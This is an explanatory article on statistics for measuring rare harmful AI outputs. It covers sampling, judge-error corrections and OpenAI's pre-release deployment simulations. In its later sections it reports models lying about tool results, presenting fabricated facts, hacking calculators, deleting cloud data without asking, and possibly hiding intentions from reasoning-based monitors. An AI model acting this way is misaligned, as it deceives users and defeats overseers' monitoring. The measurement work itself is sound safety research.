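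Neyman allocation uses the rates the analyst is trying to estimate, so the analyst has to guess them from a pilot sample or an earlier model. The guess can be rough. If the analyst thought the sensitive rate was four times its true value, the sensitive context would get 16.5% of the labels and the standard error of R would be 3.5 instead of 3.4.

The analyst must also know each output's context before choosing which outputs to label, which is a harder requirement. In practice, this means running a classifier that uses little compute over all the traffic or a very large sample of it. If the classifier misclassifies some sensitive conversations as ordinary use, R remains unbiased as long as the weights are based on the classifier's own classes. But the conditional rate then applies to conversations classified as sensitive, and it may differ from the rate among people in crisis.

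### Drawing by a risk score

A classifier can also give every item a risk score, so that the chance of selection varies by item and not only by context. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views times its risk score plus a small constant. A language model then labels the selected items, and the risk score never counts as a label.

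High-risk items are over-represented in the sample, so each item gets a weight equal to the inverse of its selection probability. An output with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth as much. For AI outputs, where there are no view counts to include, the estimate is

R = Σ(yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ(1 / pᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 if sampled output i is harmful and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probability of drawing it. Restricting both sums to the outputs in one context gives r(c), so one sample can serve many contexts. (Some rare-event methods apply the same idea, under the name importance sampling, to outputs that the model generates for the purpose.)

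In three of Pinterest's policy areas, the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone. But relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, with 10,000 labels and violations in 0.5% of items, using the unmodified score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the unmodified score.

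This happens because a few low-score items then carry very large weights. Analysts track this with the effective sample size, (Σaᵢ)² / Σaᵢ², where aᵢ is each item's weight. It equals the actual sample size when all weights are equal. In Pinterest's simulation, it fell to about 1% of the actual size at the fourth power, so 10,000 labels were equivalent to about 100 equally weighted ones.

A weaker score widens the interval but does not bias the estimate. When Dobi and colleagues degraded the score in simulation, the bias stayed below 0.3%, while the interval grew by 27% under moderate degradation and 63% under severe. The effective sample size hardly changed, so Pinterest also monitors the number of violations it finds.

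An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many samples, but a single sample can still be badly wrong if the score misses a whole kind of harm. Suppose the score puts 1% of an assistant's traffic in a high-risk group, and the analyst labels 90,000 conversations from that group and 10,000 from the rest. A new kind of harm occurs at 1 per 100,000 overall, but only in the low-risk group. The 10,000 labels there would miss it in about 90% of samples. In most of the others, they would include one case, giving an estimated rate of 9.9 per 100,000, about ten times the true rate. A uniform sample of 100,000 would miss the harm about 37% of the time. When a sample contains none of these cases, the uncertainty interval doesn't reflect the error from missing them, because the sample has no information about their effect on the estimate.

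The bias becomes permanent if some outputs can never be selected. Pinterest's small constant prevents this, and items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content can still be sampled. The Claude.ai study lacked this protection because nobody graded the conversations that its first classifier discarded. In validation, that classifier kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential or a related risk factor such as vulnerability. If the same figure holds for disempowerment potential alone in live traffic, the published rates are about a tenth too low. A random sample of 10,000 discarded conversations would then contain roughly 10 to 25 missed cases, enough for a rough correction.

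The rarer the harm, the larger a change must be for these methods to detect it. Pinterest's typical configurations use 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day and can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% between two weeks. For the invented model, with 100,000 labels a day and the same standard (80% power at the 5% significance level), the smallest detectable change would be about 26% with Neyman allocation and about 34% with uniform sampling. These calculations assume that the judge's labels are correct, but when harm is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can distort the estimate.

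### Many outputs from one user

The intervals above treat every sampled output as separate evidence. This is justified if the analyst picks outputs one by one at random and wants the rate in that same traffic, even if some users appear several times. The analyst can't assume this when labelling every output from a sample of users or conversations, or when generalising from this month's users to next month's.

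Suppose the 1,000 sensitive outputs come from 200 users, with five outputs each. The ten harmful outputs could come from ten different users or from only two. The rate is 1% either way, but in the second case the analyst has seen two bad episodes rather than ten. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for clustered standard errors that takes this into account. Applied to users, it is approximately

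SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over users of (Σ over that user's outputs of (y − r))² )

The inner sum adds up each user's deviations from the average before the total is squared, so several harmful outputs from one user raise the standard error more than the same number spread across users. If ten users have one harmful output each, the standard error is 308 per 100,000, about the same as the 315 from the ordinary formula. If two users have five each, it is 704.

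With only two affected users, counting users and using an exact interval is safer. Two out of 200 gives a range of 121 to 3,565 per 100,000, with an upper limit almost thirty times the lower one. Treating the outputs as independent gives a narrower range of 481 to 1,831.

Miller developed the formula for benchmarks with groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage of text. On three such benchmarks, the clustered standard error was 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times the ordinary one. The correction for users could be larger or smaller, depending on how concentrated the harm is. Many published evaluations don't report error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for calculating them.

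Drawing fewer outputs from each of more users reduces the problem. With 1,000 labels, labelling one output from each of 1,000 users gives more information about the wider population than labelling five from each of 200. The analyst must then weight each output by the total number of outputs its user received, or the result will be the average of users' individual rates instead of the rate across all outputs.

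### Contexts with few cases

Narrow contexts are more informative than broad ones, but each contains fewer outputs. Suppose a developer divides sensitive use into 200 narrow contexts and labels 100 outputs in each. If every context had a true rate of 1%, more than a third would show no harmful outputs and a few would show four or more, so ranking the contexts by their raw rates would mostly reflect luck.

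Partial pooling reduces this noise by combining each context's own data with the average across contexts. A hierarchical model does this by assuming that the true rates come from a common distribution, which it estimates from all 200 contexts together. If that distribution is Beta(a, b), with mean μ = a/(a + b), the estimate for a context with k harmful outputs in n is

(k + a) / (n + a + b)

The estimate for each context is a weighted average of its raw rate, k/n, and the common mean, μ. The weight on the raw rate is n/(n + a + b), so the raw rate counts for more in contexts with more data. When the true rates appear to differ more between contexts, a + b is smaller and the model pulls the estimates less toward μ.

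Suppose the fit gives a = 4 and b = 396, which means an average rate of 1% that gets as much weight as 400 extra outputs. A context with no harmful outputs in 100 then gets an estimate of 0.8% instead of zero, and one with three gets 1.4% instead of 3%. If the true rates follow this distribution, the typical error falls from 0.99 to 0.44 percentage points. Without pooling, the developer would need five times as many labels to get the same improvement.

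Pooling makes the estimate less accurate for any context whose rate really differs from the others. If a context's true rate is 5% and five of its 100 sampled outputs are harmful, the pooled estimate is only 1.8%, and its 95% interval of 0.8% to 3.1% excludes the true rate. The exact interval from that context's data alone is much wider, at 1.6% to 11.3%, but includes the true rate. With 100 harmful outputs among 2,000 labelled ones, the pooled estimate would rise to 4.3%.

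Five harmful outputs in a sample of 100 are not enough for the model to distinguish a dangerous context from an unlucky sample. Under the common distribution, about 1% of contexts would show five or more, so a developer with 200 contexts should expect about two such results even if every context follows that distribution. It makes sense to label more outputs from such a context, and to publish raw counts next to pooled estimates so that readers can see which estimates pooling changed most.

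Pooling also works better among similar contexts. Pooling suicidal crisis with other emergencies requires weaker assumptions than pooling it with exam stress. Pooling improves the estimate of the overall rate much less than the estimates for individual contexts, because many of the chance errors in separate contexts cancel out when added together.

### Who is missing from the logs

Each method so far describes only the traffic that the analyst can sample. Neither OpenAI's study nor the Claude.ai study covered enterprise or API use, and OpenAI's also left out people who had opted out of training. Meta says that its prevalence measurement covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but excludes private messages. Almost all the conversations that an AI developer needs to measure are private, so they most closely resemble the messages that Meta excludes.

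A larger sample from the same logs does not correct for conversations missing from them. If 30% of use is missing and has three times the logged rate of 19.9 per 100,000, the true overall rate is 31.8, which is 60% higher than the logged rate. How much the analyst can correct depends on why the missing users differ. If they have the same harmful-output rate within each context but ask more sensitive questions, knowing their context mix is enough. For example, if 3% of their use were sensitive instead of 1%, their overall rate would be 39.7. But people who opt out may also describe their problems differently and get different answers, and the logs contain no evidence about that.

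Products missing from the sample are easier to describe, though not to measure. Enterprise and API use can be separate contexts, each with its own share and an unknown rate, so the gap is at least visible. Conversations with attachments are harder to separate because they span many topics. Someone who uploads a blood test result and someone who types in the numbers are both asking about health, but OpenAI's sample included only the second.

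Users may also delete chats because the output was harmful, which would make the logged rate too low. If they deleted half of the harmful outputs and a tenth of the harmless ones, the invented model's logged rate would be about 11 per 100,000 instead of 19.9. Weighting by context could not correct this, because harmful outputs would be more likely to be missing within every context. The bias could also go the other way, since Claude.ai users tended to approve of conversations with disempowerment potential and may be more likely to keep them. Williams and colleagues do not say how they treated deleted chats.

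## How do mistakes by the automated judge distort the rates?

The intervals in the previous section assume that the judge labels every output correctly. Real judges miss some harmful outputs and flag some harmless ones. When harm is rare, false flags distort the rate more than misses do, because there are far more harmless outputs to mislabel. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand can make the measured rate more than ten times too high.

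### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If the true rate is r, the share of all outputs that the judge flags is

q = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose the true harmful-output rate r is 10 per 100,000, as in the invented model's ordinary use, and the judge flags 90% of harmful outputs (s = 0.9) and 0.1% of harmless ones (f = 0.1%). Among 100,000 outputs, it flags nine of the ten harmful ones and about 100 of the 99,990 harmless ones. The flagged rate is therefore about 109 per 100,000, and about 92% of the flags are false.

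Solving the equation for r gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

r = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here the correction gives (109 − 100) / 0.899, or 10 per 100,000, which is the true rate. Subtracting 100 removes the false flags, and dividing by 0.899 makes up for the missed cases. The correction only makes sense if s is larger than f, meaning the judge is more likely to flag a harmful output than a harmless one.

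### Why the correction is fragile when harm is rare

Nobody knows f exactly, so people estimate it by labeling a set of harmless outputs and counting how many the judge flagged. If the judge flagged ten out of 10,000, the exact 95% interval for f is 0.048% to 0.184%. The corrected rate is then 68 per 100,000 using the lower limit and −83 per 100,000 using the upper limit.

The formula returns a negative rate whenever the estimate of f is higher than the flagged rate. This can easily happen by chance. Even if the judge's true f is 0.1%, about 42% of samples of 10,000 harmless outputs would contain 11 or more false flags, which is enough to make the result negative. It can also happen because the labelled cases are harder than live traffic. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, cut off their intervals at 0 and 1. A zero produced this way is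 not evidence that the harm is absent, and replacing negative estimates with zeros across many contexts would make the overall rate too high on average.

Errors in s distort the corrected rate much less than errors in f. Using 0.8 for s instead of 0.9 would change the corrected rate from 10 to 11 per 100,000, while using 0.09% for f instead of 0.1% would change it to 21. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that small errors in s and f affect the estimate in the ratio r to 1 − r. When r is 10 per 100,000, an error in f therefore changes the estimate about 10,000 times as much as an equally large error in s.

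A very low flagged rate limits how high f can be. Apart from sampling error, f can't be much higher than the 3.7 per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.4's unsafe self-harm outputs. But the true rate could be anywhere from zero, if every flag was false, to 3.7/s per 100,000. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, and they warn that these may be imperfect. An ordinary validation set would be too small to settle the question. Even if the judge raised no false flags on 3,000 harmless outputs, f could, judging by that test alone, be as high as 0.1%, which is 27 times the published rate.

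False flags also build up when a test samples the same prompt many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests and drew 10,000 responses to each. For Llama-3.1-8B, a judge model labelled a single response harmful for 1.6% of requests, and at least one of the 10,000 responses harmful for 74.0%. A judge with an f of 1 in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests even if the tested model never produced a harmful one. For Olmo-3-7B, however, the judge flagged at least one response for only 17.9% of requests, so f on that model's responses was at most about 2 per 100,000 if false flags were equally likely for every request. It could be higher for Llama, whose responses may be harder to judge.

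### Judge errors that vary by context

A judge with the same s and f everywhere still makes contexts look more alike than they are. In the invented model's sensitive use, where the true rate is 1,000 per 100,000, the judge would flag 999, because 99 false flags nearly offset the 100 harmful outputs it misses. In ordinary use, where the true rate is 10, it would flag 109. The true rates differ by a factor of 100, but the flagged rates differ by a factor of 9. Sensitive use accounts for half of the harmful outputs but only 8% of the flags, so a developer who relied on the flags would mistakenly put most of the effort into ordinary use.

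Judges are also rarely equally reliable in every context, as Shen and colleagues point out. A good reply to someone in crisis may discuss suicide or medication at length, and a judge could easily mistake it for a harmful one. Suppose f is 1% in sensitive use and 0.1% in ordinary use. An analyst who estimates a single f from a random sample of all traffic gets 0.109%. The table shows the result of using that value in both contexts, with all rates per 100,000 and no sampling error.

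| Context | True rate | Flagged rate | Corrected with a single f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 109 | 0.1 |
| Sensitive | 1,000 | 1,890 | 1,981 |
| All use | 19.9 | 126.8 | 19.9 |

The overall rate is exactly right, but ordinary use looks almost free of harm and sensitive use looks twice as harmful as it is. The overall rate would become wrong if the mix of contexts changed, because the single f is an average that depends on that mix. To correct the rate for each context, the analyst needs human labels from every context.

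### Judge errors that vary by model

If s and f are the same for models A and B in a given context, the difference between their flagged rates is

q(B) − q(A) = (s − f) × (r(B) − r(A))

The comparison then correctly shows which model has the higher rate but understates the gap. This is a good reason to use one judge for both models. But a new model may write in a different style, which can change s and f even with the same judge. The invented cases below compare an old model with two possible successors in the sensitive context, with rates per 100,000.

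| Model | True rate | s | f | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.1% | 999 |
| Successor that quotes users' alarming messages | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.6% | 1,494 |
| Successor that words harmful advice cautiously | 1,500 | 0.6 | 0.1% | 999 |

The automated judge's mistakes make the successor that quotes users look 50% more harmful than the old model, when it is actually no more harmful. They also hide the fact that the cautiously worded successor is 50% more harmful than the old model.

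Williams and colleagues set their grading prompts before release and used the same prompts on live traffic afterwards, so a change in the judge can't explain any difference between the forecast and the live rate. But the two rates can agree closely and both be wrong. If the judge misgrades responses because of the new model's style, it will do so both before and after release.

Correcting the new model's rate with the old model's s and f does not help either. For the successor that quotes users, it gives 1,551 per 100,000, further from the truth than the raw 1,494. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that differences in judge error between models carry over into the corrected comparison, multiplied by 1/(s − f). This multiplier is small for a good judge and very large for a poor one.

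Fiedler found a severe case in the biology section of MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw labels from the judge, Mistral Large, made it appear 12.7 points less accurate. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened this false gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3. The judge was bad at this task, especially on Gemma's answers, where s − f was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Because these are exam answers rather than harmful outputs, the example doesn't show how often this happens in safety tests.

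A developer reporting rare harms should publish f itself, with its interval, next to the flagged rate. Fiedler recommends publishing s − f for each model and the difference between models, but for rare harms these figures are not enough to reveal the distortion. In the invented case, s − f is 0.899 for the old model and 0.894 for the successor that quotes users. Both values look excellent and the difference looks trivial, yet it makes the successor appear 50% worse.

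### What human labels can repair

The remedy that takes the least work is to have people review the flagged outputs. The judge flags about 1,090 of a million ordinary outputs from the invented model. Reviewing all of them would confirm 90 as harmful, or 9 per 100,000 outputs, and remove the false flags.

The ten harmful outputs that the judge missed are among almost 999,000 unflagged ones, so people also need to label a random sample of unflagged outputs. A sample of 10,000 would probably contain no harmful ones, but by the rule of three, the judge could still be missing up to 30 per 100,000. Lowering that limit to 3 would take a sample of 100,000, none of them harmful. The second look at flagged outputs gives a good lower bound with about a thousand labels, but a good upper bound takes many more. Sampling the unflagged outputs by risk score can reduce the number needed.

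Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many judge labels with a small set of human ones, without estimating s or f. The analyst runs the judge on a large sample, has people label a random sample of m outputs from the same traffic, and calculates

r = q + (1/m) × Σ(yⱼ − ŷⱼ)

where q is the flagged rate in the large sample, yⱼ is the human label of output j (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and ŷⱼ is the judge's label of the same output. The second term is the judge's average error. For the successor that quotes users, q is 1,494 per 100,000. Suppose people label 10,000 of its sensitive outputs and find 100 harmful ones, while the judge flags 149 of the same outputs. The average error is then −49 in 10,000, or −490 per 100,000, and the estimate is 1,004, close to the true 1,000.

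Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that if the human-labelled outputs are a random subset of the traffic, PPI is unbiased and, in large samples, more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because this condition often fails, for example when a developer reuses an old labelled set with a different share of harmful outputs. PPI is then biased, while Rogan-Gladen still works if s and f have stayed the same. Fiedler's results show that it is risky to assume they have when the labels come from a different model. For a new model, it is safer to collect fresh labels from its own traffic and use PPI.

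A refined version, PPI++, lets the analyst choose how much to rely on the judge:

r = ȳ + λ × (q − q′)

Here ȳ is the share of the labelled sample that humans marked harmful, and q′ is the share of that sample that the judge flagged. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The table shows how many human labels each method needs to match the precision of 1,000 human labels without a judge. It applies the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues to the invented model, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1% in both contexts, unlimited judge labels and the best possible λ.

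| Method | Ordinary use | Sensitive use |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 12,500 | 240 |
| PPI | 10,100 | 200 |
| PPI++ | 930 | 190 |

In sensitive use, the judge saves about four-fifths of the human labeling. In ordinary use, most of its flags are false, so the first two corrections are much worse than ignoring the judge. PPI++ avoids this by setting λ to about 0.08, but it saves only 7% of the labeling. The analyst must also estimate λ, which is difficult in a context where about one in 10,000 human-labeled outputs is harmful.

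Experiments with real judges also give mixed results. Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan-Gladen correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. They also compared seven judges with the simpler method of estimating the win rate directly from the same human labels, and none of the seven gave a more precise estimate. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was more precise than the simpler method.

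In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size. It estimated a gap of 14.9 points, about three times the true gap of 4.8, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true value. The judge was poor enough that Fiedler advises caution with any estimate based on it.

To make better use of few human labels, Shen and colleagues estimated r, s and f together, restricting s and f to ranges that the labels make plausible. They tested this on unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B to prompts from the SafeRLHF dataset, with a Llama model as the judge. The mean squared error was about 9% lower than with the best existing methods. When they also let s and f vary with the judge's confidence, it was over 30% lower with few labels. Because the error is squared, typical errors were about 5% and 16% smaller. These improvements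 are useful but far too small to make up for an f that is ten times the true rate.

### Harms visible only in the model's reasoning

Human labels are only a reliable standard if people can see the harm. Human labelers, like the judge, may lack facts about the user's circumstances, and some harms depend on the reasoning behind the model's reply. Williams and colleagues track "fabricated facts", where a model presents something as true although its written reasoning, or chain of thought, indicates that it is not. Someone who reads only the reply can't distinguish this from an honest mistake. This category had the highest rate of their 20 for GPT-5.4, at 322 per 100,000 turns.

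OpenAI's judge reads the model's full reasoning when checking for this and other kinds of misaligned behaviour, but outside researchers usually can't. To test how much this matters, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5 models answer prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and compared the resulting rates with those in live traffic. For misaligned behaviour, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the judge saw the reasoning and 3.1 when it did not. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test covered only a few categories, and much of the error in both cases may come from WildChat's older conversations. The result is therefore weak evidence that outsiders can do without the reasoning.

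A judge can also miss fabrication even when it has access to the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions. If fabrication stayed equally common but the judge's sensitivity fell from 0.9 to 0.45, the flagged rate would drop by almost half, and the new model would appear to fabricate less often. Human reviewers reading the same transcripts would miss the same cases, so the PPI estimate would also be too low.

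## Can the rate in deployment be predicted before release?

A developer can roughly predict the rate by having the new model answer real messages sent to the previous model and measuring how often its replies are harmful. In the main published test, half of the forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 of the live rate, but one was 21 times too low. Assuming that the rate would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall.

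Sampling live traffic gives a rate only after release, when users have already received the harmful outputs. Ordinary safety tests come earlier, but their prompts don't represent normal use. Deployment simulation is meant to give a representative rate before release.

### Replaying old conversations to a new model

Williams and colleagues, who all work at OpenAI, carry out deployment simulation in five steps:

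1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from the current model's recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each category of misbehaviour, including any new ones, and have the judge label the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
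5. After release, use the same judge and prompts on the new model's live traffic and compare the results.

The forecast combines the old model's context mix with the new model's conditional rates:

R(simulated) = Σ w_old(c) × r_new(c)

The live rate depends on w_new(c) instead. If sensitive use of the invented model grew from 1% to 2% after release, its live rate would be 29.8 per 100,000, but the forecast would still be 19.9. The simulation doesn't account for new users or for existing users who ask a better model for different things.

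The prefix also contains earlier replies by the old model, which can make the new model look more like the old one. Suppose the first reply in a conversation is harmful 0.5% of the time with the old model and 2% with the new one. The new model's second reply is harmful 1% of the time after a harmless first reply and 50% of the time after a harmful one. Then 2.0% of its second replies would be harmful in live use, but only 1.2% in the simulation, which uses the old model's first replies.

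The simulation stops after one new reply, so it doesn't show how the user and the new model would continue the conversation. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve the estimates. The conversation's original environment is also hard to reproduce, because web pages and files may have changed since.

### How accurate the forecasts were

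The test used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The judge tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe self-harm advice, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception or evasion, such as lying about tool results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but the team fixed its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the live results.

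Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's. The other uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The prompts cover only nine of the categories.

In those nine categories, 13 live rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the five cases behind this gap concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes.

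However, a developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot. For the 14 smaller changes in the same nine categories, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, little better than chance. Some of these changes were too small to matter, but the simulation sometimes predicted a large change that didn't happen. For GPT-5.2, it predicted that unsafe self-harm outputs would fall from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000, but the live rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0.

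Across 60 combinations of model and category, the forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation comes from stable differences between categories. For example, concealed uncertainty is always far more common than extremism. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's live rates. Both methods have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

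The table shows seven of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, with rates per 100,000 assistant turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
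| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

The simulation correctly forecast that the rate of lying about tools would triple. It did not predict the rise in replies encouraging emotional reliance, which more than doubled. Based on the simulation, a developer would have expected calculator hacking to almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

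### The preregistered comparison

Before looking at GPT-5.4's live results, the team registered the claim that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change. The score for a forecast rate p was

−[k × ln(p) + (n − k) × ln(1 − p)] / n

where k is the number of flagged outputs among n live ones. This is the average negative log-likelihood, and a lower score means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the claim failed (p = 0.66).

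The score gives more weight to errors in common categories, so a few categories largely decided the result. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts had been left out, but it would have done much worse if lying about tools had been left out. The test therefore gives no good reason to prefer the simulation for every category, though it doesn't show that the simulation is useless.

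The simulation did better in categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the no-change forecast in eight of 11. This comparison favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in these categories. Still, these are the cases a developer most needs to know about. Two of the three categories where the simulation did not beat the forecast, emotional reliance and mental health, concern users who may be vulnerable.

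The second registered claim was that the simulation would predict live rates more accurately than Challenging Prompts. The team converted scores on those prompts into predicted live rates by fitting a line for each category to data from three earlier models, so this baseline was fragile. The simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the team found and fixed an error in the baseline after seeing the live results, and Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmatory.

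The final comparison also uses forecasts made after GPT-5.4's release. The team registered its first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, and those forecasts did not significantly beat either baseline (p = 0.64 and p = 0.13). It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The first set is closer to what a developer would have had when deciding whether to release the model.

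### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations changed or because the simulated setting differed from the live product. To separate the two, the team also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own live traffic, which is possible only after release. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / live rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / live rate)

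The first ratio is the prefix error, because only the source of the conversations differs. The second is the environment error, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same but the setting differs. The two errors can partly cancel if one raises the predicted rate and the other lowers it.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The environment must therefore have made the calculator-hacking forecast too low by a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software used to sample replies differed from the live product's, and say they have since fixed this.

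Using only the most recent conversations might reduce prefix error, because rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than between successive models. But OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during those weeks, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation came from changes in use.

A developer can check the environment before release by running the old model on its own prefixes and comparing the result with that model's live rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this check for GPT-5.5, with a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance. The check can't show whether the environment would hide a behaviour that only the new model has.

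To reduce environment error, the card compares GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated rate with GPT-5.5's simulated rate rather than its live rate. If the environment makes both simulated rates too low by the same factor, the error cancels. Multiplying the old model's live rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's gives a forecast of the new model's live rate. In the nine categories with published data, this method would have reduced the typical forecast error for GPT-5.4 from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4. The forecast for harassment would have improved most, from a factor of 1.7 to 1.2, but some others would have been worse.

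For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast about 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer disallowed mental health responses than for GPT-5.5. It treated changes as significant at the 10% level and did not correct for testing many categories, so some of the reported changes may be due to chance. In the card, OpenAI could not fairly score its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. Across the paper and this card, GPT-5.4 is the only model whose blind forecasts OpenAI has scored against live traffic.

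The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has an even shorter record, with only one success. It would have found calculator hacking, a fairly common behaviour, before GPT-5.1's release, but the team ran the audit in hindsight, when they already knew about the behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

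### Simulating tools for coding agents

The environment is hardest to reproduce when the model acts as an agent, because it may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and online services. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses.

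This tool simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to online services. It could also run some commands on the copied code and return the real output.

The team tested it on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. GPT-5.5 continued conversations that had originally involved GPT-5.4, and a judge based on GPT-5.4 was given a real and a simulated ending and tried to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

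Fooling the judge is only indirect evidence that the rates are right. A more direct check ran GPT-5.4 on its own old tasks. OpenAI reported that the resulting misalignment rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones. Later judges were harder to fool. As the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the simulated ending 42% of the time for its own replies and 42.6% for those of GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026.

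The GPT-5.6 simulation predicted that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of Sol's use inside OpenAI then showed increases of similar size. This supports the method, but the simulation was not a clean forecast, since some of its prefixes came from employees already using an early version of Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with Sol on the same 54,218 coding tasks. The judge flagged a serious action in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, or 53% fewer for Astra. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for this reduction is about 30% to 70%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

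Errors by the judge could be a bigger problem. A false-positive rate of 0.06% would be enough to produce all 34 of Astra's flags. The judge may also miss more cases from Astra than from Sol, because it relies on the model's written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there. But missed cases could explain the whole fall only if the judge detected Astra's cases at less than half the rate it detected Sol's.

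The tasks also came only from OpenAI employees, and only from cases where the team could reconstruct the files. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about risk inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently.

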